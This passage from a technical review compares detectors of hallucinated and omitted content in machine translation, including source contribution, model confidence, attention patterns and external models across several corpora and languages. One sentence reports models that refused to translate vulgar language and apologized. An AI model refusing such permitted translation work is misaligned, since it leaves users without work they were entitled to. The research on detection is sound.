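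The best detector that needed no human reference was also the simplest. Sequence log-probability, the model's average confidence in its own words, found more hallucinations than the methods designed for that purpose. It costs nothing extra, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. The specialized methods failed in different ways:

- A search for repeated phrases raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations.
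- A search for identical translations of different sentences found 7 of the 118 fully detached hallucinations and flagged 18 correct translations.
- High attention to the source's end-of-sentence token, which several earlier studies had linked to hallucination, mostly picked out correct translations.

Papers that use this corpus report different numbers of hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues count 294 hallucinations and 1,073 lesser errors, while Dale and colleagues count 323 and 1,044. Both count 2,048 correct translations, so the difference is 29 translations that Guerreiro and colleagues treat as lesser errors and Dale and colleagues treat as hallucinations. Onyshchuk and colleagues count 324 hallucinations because they include every translation with at least one hallucination label. A translation can have more than one label, for example if it is both repetitive and strongly detached.

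### Source contribution on the annotated corpus

Dale and colleagues were the first to test source contribution on natural hallucinations. They ran ALTI+ on the model that produced the translations and compared it with sequence log-probability and with external models that evaluate the finished translation.

Besides AUC, they report precision at the threshold where recall reaches 90%.

| Detector | All hallucinations: AUC | Precision at 90% recall | Fully detached only: AUC | Precision at 90% recall |
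|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ source contribution | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| LaBSE (external) | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI (external) | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |
| LASER (external) | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| COMET-QE (external) | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |

Source contribution, measured with ALTI+, was more than twice as precise as log-probability at detecting fully detached hallucinations. To find 90 out of 100 of them, ALTI+ would also flag about 44 other translations, while log-probability would flag about 200.

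When all types of hallucination are included, the advantage disappears. ALTI+ has a slightly higher AUC than log-probability but slightly lower precision. A precision of 12.5% is nearly useless, because flagging every translation would achieve 9.5%, the share of hallucinations in the corpus.

Two of the external methods, LaBSE and LASER, turn the source and the translation into vectors and measure their similarity. LaBSE was trained to pick the right translation of a sentence from among wrong ones, which is close to the task here. LASER's training did not involve ranking translations, and it did much worse. XNLI judges whether the translation follows from the source and whether the source follows from the translation. COMET-QE estimates translation quality and could not tell hallucinations from milder errors.

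LaBSE and XNLI were clearly better than ALTI+ at detecting hallucinations in general. ALTI+ matched them on fully detached hallucinations without using an external model. That makes ALTI+ useful for languages with no good external model, although it requires access to the translation model's internals.

This comparison may favor ALTI+ because of how Guerreiro and colleagues selected the corpus. Log-probability was one of the ten detectors they used to choose translations, so the corpus contains many correct translations that log-probability wrongly ranks as suspicious. ALTI+ was not among the ten, so a correct translation that only ALTI+ would flag had little chance of being included. But the selection also helps log-probability, because the corpus contains the hallucinations it is good at finding. The net effect is unclear.

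The 118 fully detached cases also contain only 44 different translations, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. The model also produced the sentence about friendly and helpful staff when translating a German sentence about mobile phones, and a longer version of it when translating one about a camper van. Only 4 of the 44 translations are exact copies of sentences from the training data, but the others contain long stretches that occur there often. The near-perfect score may partly reflect one model's tendency to repeat a few stock sentences.

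Dale and colleagues also used source contribution to repair translations. They took 200 German sentences and their original translations, 55% of which were hallucinations. For each sentence, they generated ten alternative translations by randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the one with the highest source contribution. Human annotators found that this reduced hallucinations by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3, about as much as choosing with COMET-QE. The share of correct translations rose from 20% to 49%, compared with 56% when they chose with LaBSE.

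Some of this improvement may come from translating again. The annotators did not judge a randomly chosen alternative for comparison, and Guerreiro and colleagues had found that a hallucinating model can usually produce a good translation after small random changes to the network.

### Why partial hallucinations escape

If averaging over tokens is what hides partial hallucinations, as Dale and colleagues suspect, the share of unsupported tokens should decide which ones escape. Suppose that supported tokens have a source contribution of 0.6 and unsupported ones 0.2. If a share p of the tokens is unsupported, the average is

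0.6 − 0.4p.

With 3 unsupported tokens out of 20, a translation's source contribution is 0.54, only slightly below the 0.6 of a fully supported translation. A detector that flags values up to 0.3 would flag a translation only when at least three quarters of its tokens are unsupported. Raising the threshold to 0.54 would catch this translation, but it would also flag every correct translation whose source contribution is that low.

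The scores in the corpus fit this explanation. For strongly detached hallucinations, the distribution of source contribution has two peaks, with one group scoring like fully detached hallucinations and the other like ordinary translation errors. If averaging is responsible, the first group should contain the translations with the most unsupported tokens. Dale and colleagues left that question open because the corpus labels whole translations, not individual words.

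Log-probability, too, is averaged over tokens and shows the same two peaks. It also detects fully detached hallucinations better than other hallucinations. Both methods therefore share the problem, and scoring single words might improve them.

Milder translation errors had about the same source contribution as correct translations. The hypothesis predicts this, because a model that picks the wrong meaning of a German word is still using that word. So a normal source contribution is not evidence that a translation is accurate.

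### Detecting unusual attention

Guerreiro and colleagues tested their three optimal-transport detectors on the same corpus. Wass-to-Unif detects uneven attention, Wass-to-Data detects attention unlike that in good translations, and Wass-Combo combines the two.

Across all hallucinations, Wass-Combo reached an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.843 for ALTI+ and 0.834 for log-probability. (The last two figures differ slightly from those of Dale and colleagues, probably in part because the papers count hallucinations differently.) At 90% recall, Wass-Combo flagged 48% of the translations that were not hallucinations, compared with 59% for log-probability and 66% for ALTI+. LaBSE still did much better, with an AUC of 0.917 and a false-positive rate of 27%.

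The results by type explain most of these differences. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the false-positive rate at 90% recall.

| Detector | Fully detached | Oscillatory | Strongly detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 0.98, 2% | 0.71, 77% | 0.74, 89% |
| Wass-to-Unif | 0.96, 3% | 0.70, 79% | 0.72, 88% |
| Wass-to-Data | 0.88, 37% | 0.88, 40% | 0.78, 64% |
| Wass-Combo | 0.97, 4% | 0.86, 41% | 0.79, 65% |
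| Sequence log-probability | 0.96, 5% | 0.71, 73% | 0.80, 65% |
| LaBSE | 0.99, 1% | 0.85, 50% | 0.90, 29% |

To find 90% of strongly detached hallucinations, ALTI+ also flags 89% of the other translations. This is no better than random guessing, which would flag 90% of them. ALTI+'s AUC of 0.74 indicates that it is still useful at stricter thresholds, where it finds the more obvious cases.

ALTI+ measures how much the source contributes and Wass-to-Unif measures how evenly the model attends to it, yet the two have almost the same profile. This is plausibly because heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token both makes attention uneven and lowers source contribution.

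Wass-to-Data is good at finding repetitive translations, partly because of attention and partly because it compares each translation only with good translations of similar length. A translation that repeats itself is often too long for its source sentence, so its attention covers fewer source tokens than is normal for its length. Without the length restriction, the false-positive rate over all hallucinations rose from 48% to 57%.

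Some hallucinations have normal attention. Wass-Combo missed translations that copied the German sentence, because the model had attended to it word by word, as in a correct translation. It also missed mild repetitions, such as "unmistakable in design and design". Copies are easy to catch by comparing the translation with the source.

The methods make different mistakes, so it helps to combine them. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation (2024)* searched for the best combinations of detectors on this corpus. The best set of four was ALTI+, Wass-Combo, LaBSE and a newer quality-estimation model, and the best set of five added log-probability. More recent work also draws on these methods, with Vasileva and Sim naming ALTI+ and the optimal-transport detector as the inspiration for their own 2026 detection method.

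### Hallucinations with a high source contribution

Xu and colleagues asked whether the amount of source contribution is the right thing to measure. They compared three hypotheses about what happens inside a model that hallucinates:

- **Low source contribution:** the source as a whole contributes too little.
- **Local source contribution:** a few source tokens supply most of the contribution.
- **Static source contribution:** the same source tokens keep contributing in the same proportions as the output grows.

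They used relevance propagation to test these on the English–Chinese hallucinations they had produced by damaging sentences. They had started with 50,000 sentences and kept a case if the translation of the undamaged sentence was reasonably good, the translation of the damaged one had almost nothing in common with it, and the model had not just copied the input. An extra word at the start of the sentence caused 1,307 of the hallucinations, misspellings caused 623, and stray capitals caused 270.

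The first hypothesis failed, since the source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the original translations. The hallucinations also did not rely more on the end-of-sentence token, which supplied 10.8% of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in the original translations.

The other two hypotheses held. In hallucinations, fewer source tokens made a large contribution, and those that did were mostly near the beginning of the sentence. This pattern also appeared when the misspellings or capitals were at random positions, so an inserted first word could explain it only in some cases.

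The difference was larger for the third hypothesis. To test it, Xu and colleagues defined a *staticity* score. They write the contributions of all source tokens to one output token as a vector, cut the output into segments of k tokens, and average the vectors within each segment. The score is the average cosine similarity between neighboring segments:

s_k = average over j of cos(m_j, m_{j+1}),

where m_j is the average vector of segment j. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two vectors. For contributions, which are never negative, it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical proportions.

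For example, take a source of three tokens and segments of one token each:

| | Contributions to one output token | Contributions to the next | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal translation | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Static, high contribution | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Static, falling contribution | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the model moves from one source word to the next. In the other two rows, it does not move on. These two rows have the same staticity score, although the source's total share stays at 0.8 in the second row and drops from 0.8 to 0.4 in the third. Staticity therefore detects a lack of movement through the source, which the total share does not show. Comparing longer segments helps detect repetitive output. If the model alternates between two source words, neighboring pairs of tokens look alike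 even though neighboring single tokens look different.

Staticity was 3.2 standard deviations higher in repetitive hallucinations than in the original translations, and 2.2 standard deviations higher in fluent hallucinations. When Xu and colleagues used attention weights instead of relevance propagation, fluent hallucinations appeared less static than the originals, so the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same translations.

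### A classifier based on the pattern of contributions

Xu and colleagues then built a detector from the two patterns, using a neural network with one hidden layer and fewer than 400 parameters. Its inputs are the staticity scores for several segment lengths and the contributions of the first and last few source tokens, each relative to the source's total. Because of this scaling, the detector gets almost no information about how much the source contributed overall. They trained it on about 1,000 translations of damaged and undamaged sentences.

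The test used natural hallucinations. Xu and colleagues translated talks from English to Chinese and legal texts from German to English, selected mostly translations that scored badly on automatic metrics, and had bilingual annotators label them. The annotators labeled 111 of the 408 Chinese translations and 189 of the 423 English ones as hallucinations. A translation counted as a hallucination only if large segments were unrelated to the source, while a few unsupported phrases counted as a lesser error.

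| Detector | German–English: AUC | English–Chinese: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution patterns, from relevance propagation | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| The same patterns, from attention weights | 0.701 | 0.686 |
| The translation model's probability score | 0.377 | 0.498 |
| LASER | 0.895 | 0.753 |
| COMET-QE | 0.824 | 0.894 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on artificial hallucinations | 0.456 | 0.933 |

The small classifier was the best detector for both language pairs. The second-best detector on the Chinese translations was XLM-R, a large multilingual model trained further on about 300,000 artificial examples. XLM-R did worse than guessing on the German legal texts, which were very different from the news articles in its training data. The contribution patterns generalized to the legal texts much better.

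The model's confidence was useless here, although it had been the best reference-free detector on the corpus of Guerreiro and colleagues. According to Xu and colleagues, the model often gave low probabilities to faithful translations with rare words and high probabilities to hallucinations made of common words. Rare words may be more of a problem in legal texts and talks because these differ from the training data.

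Xu and colleagues also removed one group of the classifier's inputs at a time. Without the staticity scores, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.766 for German and from 0.965 to 0.800 for Chinese. Without the contributions of the first and last source tokens, it barely changed, at 0.927 and 0.961, although the balance of precision and recall at the fixed threshold got worse for German. The classifier therefore succeeds mostly by detecting when the model keeps using the source in the same way at every step.

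The classifier's most common false alarms were incomprehensible translations that still followed the source phrase by phrase. Incomplete translations were the second most common. The classifier missed some hallucinations in which the model had trouble translating a long stretch of rare words. Hallucinations made up between a quarter and almost half of these test sets, far more than in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues examined ordinary use separately with news articles.

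### Why the results conflict

The source contributed less than usual to fully detached hallucinations in Guerreiro and colleagues' corpus, but slightly more than usual in Xu and colleagues' damaged English sentences. The studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the conflicting results.

The attribution method alone does not explain the difference in results. Xu and colleagues used relevance propagation and Dale and colleagues used ALTI+, but Voita and colleagues used relevance propagation with the same settings as Xu and colleagues and found a lower source share after a disturbed prefix. The method may still contribute, because nobody in these studies applied both methods to the same hallucinations.

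The mix of hallucination types does not fully explain it either. Many translations of the damaged sentences were repetitive, and ALTI+ is weak at detecting repetitive hallucinations. But its AUC of 0.71 for oscillatory (repetitive) hallucinations means that their source contribution was still usually lower than that of other translations, so more of them would shrink the difference but not reverse it.

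A more convincing explanation is that the errors arose differently. A model can continue an unrelated prefix without using the source. When the source is damaged, however, the model starts with an empty prefix and has to rely on the source at first, even if it can extract little meaning from it. It may then keep returning to the same few source tokens, which together make a large contribution but carry little of the sentence's meaning. Xu and colleagues also measured only the first 15 output tokens, so their results would not show a later decline in the source's share.

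If this is right, the source contributes a similar amount to the natural hallucinations in the German–English corpus and to those from disturbed prefixes. This would make sense for stock sentences such as the one about friendly staff, because once the model has written "The staff were", the prefix makes the rest likely.

Staticity seems to depend less on what caused the hallucination. The classifier trained on damaged sentences also detected natural hallucinations, and Onyshchuk and colleagues found more static attention in the hallucinations of the German–English corpus. A direct comparison of staticity and the source's total share on the same natural hallucinations is missing. Dale and colleagues did not compute staticity, and Xu and colleagues did not report how well the total share would have detected hallucinations in their natural test sets.

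Finally, the result could depend on the language pair or the model. The evidence for a low source contribution in natural hallucinations comes from one German–English model, and the evidence against it comes from one English–Chinese model. Dale and colleagues later repeated the test on the 18 language directions of *HalOmi*.

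## Does the result hold across languages and in large language models?

Across the 18 translation directions of *HalOmi*, low source contribution still detected hallucinated translations, but the model's confidence in its output usually detected them better. There is less evidence for large language models, where low source contribution was a good detector for one model and useless for another.

### Eighteen directions, one model

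Dale and colleagues used the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation system. They paired English with five languages that have plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three that have little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba), in both directions. They also included Spanish–Yoruba, for which the model had seen no direct translations in training.

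The researchers translated Wikipedia text and comments from online discussions, then selected some translations at random and others because detectors ranked them as suspicious. These detectors included both ALTI+ and log-probability. This removes one doubt about the German–English comparison, in which log-probability was used to select translations but ALTI+ was not.

Professional translators marked each hallucinated word in the translation and each omitted word in the source. They counted a wrong word as a mistranslation, not a hallucination, if they could find any plausible link to a source word. A hallucination was *full* if it covered all but one or two words, *partial* if it covered at least three, and *word-level* if it covered only one or two. One full hallucination translated a German fragment about verified documents as "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying."

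The system also blocked any sequence of four tokens from appearing twice. Repetitive hallucinations, which ALTI+ detects poorly, were therefore probably rare.

### Results for whole translations

Dale and colleagues used a version of AUC that also counts whether a detector ranks severe hallucinations above milder ones. Log-probability averaged 0.79 over the 18 directions and ALTI+ 0.74. Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024), in *OTTAWA*, list the scores for each direction, which give these averages:

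| Detector | High-resource (10 directions) | Low-resource (6) | Spanish–Yoruba (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| ALTI+ source contribution | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Attention (Wass-Combo) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| LaBSE (external) | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| BLASER-QE (external) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Log-probability beat ALTI+ in nine of the ten high-resource directions, including German–English, where it scored 0.90 against 0.80. The slight lead of ALTI+ on the earlier German–English corpus therefore did not hold for another model. ALTI+ was ahead in five of the other eight directions.

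ALTI+ was also inconsistent across language pairs, scoring 0.97 for English–German but 0.36 for English–Russian, which is worse than guessing. Each direction has only 144 to 197 translations, and in some directions as few as 3% (about five) are hallucinations, so a few odd cases can change a score substantially. But English–Russian alone does not explain the gap, because ALTI+ still averages only 0.83 across the other high-resource directions.

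In low-resource languages, the external detectors' performance dropped the most. LaBSE fell below both log-probability and ALTI+, and XNLI fell close to chance. Dale and colleagues attribute this to a lack of relevant training data. A translation model's internal values are available in any language it translates, although they also became less informative in low-resource languages.

BLASER-QE was the exception among the external detectors. It was the best detector in low-resource languages and level with the best of the others in high-resource ones. Like LaBSE, it compares vectors that represent whole sentences (*sentence embeddings*), but its developers trained it on human ratings of how well a translation keeps the meaning, which seems to have helped. According to Huang and colleagues, the ratings covered about 123,000 translations from 24 systems in 62 language pairs.

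Experiments on question answering also suggest that internal signals remain useful in low-resource languages. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, compared four language models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the low-resource languages, but the accuracy of the hallucination detectors often fell several times less. The best detectors were small classifiers that used a model's internal values as input. However, they needed training examples in the language concerned, and they predicted whether an answer was correct, not whether it was based on a source.

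### Why the attention-based detector failed

The attention-based detector averaged only 0.53 for hallucinations. A faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the low score, because Dale and colleagues' version came within 0.02 of the published scores on the German–English corpus.

A more likely cause is the end-of-sentence token. Most heads in NLLB normally put about 75% of their attention on this token, while such heavy attention is a warning sign in the German–English model. Removing the token from the calculation raised Wass-to-Unif's score only from 0.49 to 0.55, so the token cannot be the whole explanation.

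Onyshchuk and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that attention is more concentrated in hallucinations (0.296 against 0.249 in correct translations). But they reused the German–English translations, so their result does not show that the pattern holds in other models.

### Scoring single words

ALTI+ was better than log-probability at finding individual hallucinated words, with an average AUC of 0.78 against 0.70. The gap was much larger in high-resource directions (0.87 against 0.73) than in low-resource ones (0.69 against 0.66).

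This reversal fits the suspicion that averaging over a whole translation hides short unsupported stretches. Averaging also hurts detection by log-probability, but it may help too, because rare but correct words get low probabilities. These cause false alarms when the detector scores words one at a time, but matter less in the average of a long sentence.

Dale and colleagues also tried the likelihood gap for single words, measuring how much the source adds to each word's probability. In high-resource directions, this worked better than plain log-probability.

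### Finding omissions by source use

A translation can also fail by leaving out part of the source. Source contribution is the wrong measure for such omissions because the words that do appear may all depend strongly on the source. Dale and colleagues therefore measured how much the model used each source word.

If R_t(x_i) is the contribution of source token i to output token t, the use of that source token is

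u_i = Σ_t R_t(x_i).

Averaging over the S source tokens gives the source use of the whole translation. Source contribution adds up the same values but divides by the number of output tokens, T, so the two are related:

source use = (1/S) · Σ_i u_i = (T/S) · source contribution.

Suppose a source has 20 tokens and accounts for 0.6 of the total contribution to each output token. A complete translation of 20 tokens has a source contribution and a source use of 0.6. If the translation stops after 10 tokens, the source contribution remains 0.6 but the source use falls to 0.3. In a real case from HalOmi, an English passage describes the discovery of a tomb in 1922 and then explains why the tomb mattered, but the Spanish translation omits the explanation. The translation's source contribution was a normal 0.56, but its source use was only 0.29.

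Source use detected omissions better than the other detectors Dale and colleagues tested, with an AUC of 0.77. Log-probability scored 0.56 and ordinary source contribution scored 0.48, which is no better than guessing. They excluded hallucinated translations from this test to keep the two kinds of error separate.

Under the formula, source use also depends partly on length. Huang and colleagues observe that many omissions in HalOmi are translations that end too early, and the ratio T/S alone should detect many of those. Dale and colleagues did not include this ratio in their comparison, so it is unclear how much the contributions improve detection beyond it. The values for single words, u_i, measure more than length because they indicate which source words the translation may have left out.

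### Artificial errors favor source contribution

Dale and colleagues made a second set of translations with a damaged version of the same model. They multiplied the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3, which weakens the only route from the source to the decoder, and had these translations annotated in the same way.

| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Artificial hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
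| Sequence log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ALTI+ source contribution | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The damage reversed the ranking, probably because it reduces exactly what ALTI+ measures, so the artificial errors favor that detector. The ranking stayed reversed when Dale and colleagues gave both sets the same mix of error types. For omissions, the AUC of source use dropped from 0.77 on natural translations to 0.62 on artificial ones, where XNLI scored higher.

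Anyone who had tested only on artificial errors would have picked the wrong detector. The same problem weakens the early experiments with disturbed prefixes.

### What counts as low depends on the direction

HalOmi covers only one model. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) applied ALTI+ to the M2M-100 models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, in more than 100 translation directions. The source contributed less when the models translated out of English than into it, and less in low-resource language pairs. A threshold that suits German–English could therefore raise many false alarms for English–Tamil.

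In low-resource pairs, the three M2M-100 models hallucinated in 11% to 15% of translations on average, compared with at most 0.025% in high-resource pairs. SMaLL100, a smaller model derived from the largest one, hallucinated in 2.4% of low-resource translations and had higher source contributions. Its decoder has three layers instead of twelve, which may make it depend more on the encoder's representation of the source.

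These rates seem to support the link between source contribution and hallucination, but the argument is partly circular because Guerreiro and colleagues used ALTI+, along with a check by external models, to identify the detached hallucinations. A model that relies more on its source will therefore show fewer hallucinations by this count even if its translations are no better. They found that SMaLL100's translations were not necessarily of higher quality.

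This part of the study excluded ChatGPT because ALTI+ requires access to a model's internals. In a separate test with damaged source sentences, ChatGPT's failures looked different from those of translation models. It wrote in the wrong language, added extra text or failed to translate.

### When the prompt also holds examples

*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* tests whether low source contribution is still a warning sign when instructions and examples also take a share of the total. The researchers gave models with 7 billion parameters five example translations followed by a sentence to translate. One model was Llama-2, a general language model. Another was Tower, a version of Llama-2 with further training on 20 billion tokens, a third of them from translated sentence pairs. The researchers reported AUC for the three cases with a reasonable number of fully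 detached hallucinations:

| Model and direction | Hallucinations | AUC of low source contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower, German–English | 11 of 1,021 | 0.973 |
| Tower, English–Russian | 10 of 1,107 | 0.887 |
| Llama-2, English–Russian | 23 of 1,107 | 0.523 |

Tower's hallucinations were usually exact copies of an example translation in the prompt. For instance, it translated a German remark about bicycle tires by copying the translation from the first example, which begins "There are also two beautiful parks nearby". The source contributed about a quarter as much as the German side of that example. Since the contributions add up to 1, a larger contribution from an example leaves a smaller one for the source.

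Most of Llama-2's hallucinations were not copies, and low source contribution could not detect them. Tower's high scores are therefore mainly evidence that the measure detects copying from the prompt. Comparing the output with the examples would also catch exact copies, without access to the model.

All three scores are also uncertain because there are only ten hallucinations, so each one determines a tenth of the AUC. A single wrong label could therefore change the result noticeably, and the labels came from another language model, Llama-3-70B, rather than from translators.

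### The bias toward early examples

An example's position also affects its contribution. If position did not matter, the first of five examples would contribute the most in 20% of cases. In German–English translation, it contributed the most in more than 95% of cases for Llama-2 and for a version of Tower trained without translated pairs. Training on translated pairs reduced this bias but did not remove it.

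An instruction at the start of the prompt contributed little, so position alone does not explain the bias toward the first example. When the researchers replaced the last example with the test sentence and its translation, the model only had to copy the answer, and the bias weakened greatly. In the models without translation training, though, the first example still contributed the most far more often than expected by chance. That example may also tell the model which languages and format to use.

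The source's share may therefore depend on the order of the examples as well as their number, so the threshold would need to be recalibrated for each type of prompt.

How contributions change during generation may be more informative than their average. When translating a sentence about a chair, both models initially relied more on the first example than on the source. Llama-2 then returned to its usual pattern and translated the sentence correctly, but Tower relied increasingly on the example and copied it. Other correct translations also started with a low source contribution when the examples resembled the sentence, so a low initial value is not a reliable warning.

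### Increasing the use of the source

A prompt without examples leaves the model less to copy, but the words it has already generated can still outweigh the source. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Llama-2 chat model's response to a Chinese sentence that means "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say Sorry". The model answered "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." The first word strongly influenced almost all the words after it, as the original hypothesis predicts.

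Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the model use the source more. One method increased its attention to the source words around the one it was translating. Another, *contrastive decoding*, used a form of the likelihood gap to choose each token. It picked the token with the highest value of

log P(y_t | source, y_{<t}) − α · log P(y_t | y_{<t}),

where α controls how strongly the method penalizes tokens that would be likely without the source. A third method trained the model with parts of the prefix hidden.

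Human annotators judged the results on 100 sentences. The model had originally hallucinated on 64 of them, and each method cut the number of hallucinations by a factor of at least 2.5. This suggests that some hallucinations occur because the model relies too little on the source.

However, Zhang and colleagues had selected sentences whose original translations bore little resemblance to the source, so almost any change to the model might have improved some of them, whether or not it increased reliance on the source. Ordinary training on translations, which does not specifically target source use, reduced hallucinations about as much as the first two methods. Training with a partly hidden prefix reduced them further, which is better evidence for the role of the source, but it also caused more translation errors of other kinds.

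### Additions that help the reader

By 2026, research on translation with language models had expanded to cover more kinds of faults. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts any failure to follow the translation instruction, such as leaving text untranslated, as a hallucination, and prompts a language model to find these failures. A check for low source contribution would probably miss untranslated text, because a model relies heavily on the source when copying it.

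Vasileva and Sim use the broader term *overgeneration* for content that a translation adds. Some models refused to translate vulgar language and apologized. Others put a phrase such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:" before the translation.

Some additions of a word or two are good translation. Human translators often spell out what a foreign reader would not know, a practice called *explicitation*. In one of Vasileva and Sim's examples, a model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" in Italian. In another, "Al's was around the corner" became a sentence about Al's shop. The English doesn't include the word "shop", but a reader can infer it.

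These cases are difficult to separate from harmful ones. The translation that attributed an unnamed nuclear program to North Korea also made something explicit, and may have been right. The difference is whether the source gives enough grounds for the addition, and source contribution does not measure that. "New South Wales" probably draws heavily on the source token "NSW", while "shop" may come largely from the surrounding words and the model's knowledge of English.

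Human annotators do not always make the distinction either. In HalOmi, a Spanish translation of "Speaker of the House" used the full name of the House of Representatives, and the annotators marked "of Representatives" as hallucinated. The translation's source contribution was 0.64, the same as for a correct translation in the same set of examples.

Vasileva and Sim tested two detectors on 197 English–Italian translations, 22 of which contained small unsupported additions. One was a translation-quality model they had trained further on artificial overgenerations. It raised no false alarms but found only 4 of the 22. The other used a word aligner, which matches each word in the translation with a source word, and flagged any two or more consecutive words without a match. It found 17 of the 22 but also flagged 59 translations without a labeled addition.

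Only 3 of these 59 were explicitation in the strict sense, so helpful additions were a small part of the false-alarm problem in this test. Many of the others were alignment errors, such as a failure to match the single English word "get" with a longer Italian expression. But the translations came from 2023 models, and Vasileva and Sim took their clearest examples of explicitation from newer ones, so explicitation may now account for a larger share.

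### Detectors that do not need the translation model

Vasileva and Sim chose word alignment partly because their quality checks run after translation, when the model's attention weights are no longer available. Huang and colleagues had faced the same limitation and built an aligner specifically for faulty translations. An ordinary aligner is built on the assumption that most words have a counterpart, so it may match "dog" with "cat" when there is no better match. Huang and colleagues added an empty "null" word at a typical distance from all the others. A translated word counts as unmatched if no source word fits it better than the null word does.

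Many unmatched words in the translation suggest a hallucination, and many in the source suggest an omission. On HalOmi, this aligner averaged 0.79 for each kind of error. Without access to the translation model, it matched log-probability at detecting hallucinations and slightly outperformed source use at detecting omissions. In low-resource directions it was weaker than ALTI+ at detecting hallucinations (0.67 against 0.71), and it was also worse at finding individual hallucinated words.

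*Fact over Fiction* instead trains a detector for Sinhala–English, a pair that HalOmi does not cover. The researchers damaged correct English translations, for example by swapping names, changing numbers or replacing words with their opposites. They then trained a multilingual model to mark the damaged words. On a test set made in the same way, the detector had an AUC of 0.972, compared with 0.882 for LaBSE and 0.880 for log-probability.

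Since all the damage was on the English side, the detector might have learned to spot strange English without reading the Sinhala. When the researchers removed the source, the detector's AUC fell to about 0.51. It also flagged every correct translation paired with the wrong source sentence, but only 4.5% of those paired with the right one. The detector therefore relies on the source, but a second detector that never saw the Sinhala in training still reached an AUC of 0.850, so the artificial errors are partly recognizable from the English alone.

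HalOmi's warning about artificial errors applies here too. The researchers ran the detector on ordinary output from eight translation systems, and it flagged 51 to 433 of each system's 1,485 translations. Nobody labeled these translations, so the number of correct flags is unknown. The researchers mention ALTI+ as earlier work but do not test it.

There appears to be no comparable test of source contribution on current large language models. The results for Tower and Llama-2 date from 2024, cover only one family of models, and exclude samples whose prompt and translation together exceeded 400 tokens. A new test would need a model with accessible internals and enough naturally occurring hallucinations for people to label. Finding enough hallucinations may be harder, since most of the model and language combinations in the 2024 study produced five or fewer in about a thousand translations.

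## Does the idea transfer to summarization?

The idea has transferred only weakly so far. One attention measure separated fully detached translations from correct ones very well, but it did little better than guessing on summaries of news articles. Classifiers trained on labeled examples have done better, though they rely partly on patterns that contradict the original hypothesis.

### How a summary uses its source

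Uneven attention to the source is normal in summarization, because a summary leaves out most of the document, while a translation has to cover the whole sentence. If a summary of a 500-token article draws equally on the 50 tokens that matter and ignores the rest, its distance from uniform attention is 0.9 on a scale that ends just below 1, compared with only 0.55 for the suspicious translation in the earlier example.

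Summaries also rephrase the source and add to it. Maynez and colleagues point out that an *abstractive* summary, one written in new words, naturally mixes in knowledge from the model's training data. Most research uses two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The CNN/DailyMail summaries have several sentences and stay close to the article's wording, while the XSum summaries are single sentences by BBC journalists and are much more abstractive.

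*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in XSum summaries by BART, an encoder-decoder model. The articles did not support about 30% of them, but roughly half of the unsupported ones were true. For example, one article mentioned "Mr Juncker", and the summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

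Another 2% of the entities were misreadings. One summary placed a power station in Swansea, but the article mentioned Swansea only as a man's home town. The model very likely took the name from the article, so a measure of source contribution would have little chance of detecting this error.

### A direct test with attention

In June 2026, Onyshchuk and colleagues extended the optimal-transport detectors from translation to summarization. They first ran the detectors on the German–English corpus. Unlike the original Wass-to-Unif, their version measured how concentrated the attention was at each output token, in all six decoder layers. They also added *routing consistency*, which scores how rarely the source token with the most attention changes from one step to the next.

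| AUC on translations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration (Wass-to-Unif) | 0.937 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| Difference from good translations (Wass-to-Data) | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Routing consistency | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.508 |

Attention was more concentrated and moved less in the hallucinations than in correct translations. In fully detached hallucinations, the source position that received the most attention stayed almost the same throughout. In correct translations, attention moved quickly around the source for roughly the first quarter of the output and then settled. Hallucinations lacked this early phase, so a detector might be able to flag them before the translation is complete.

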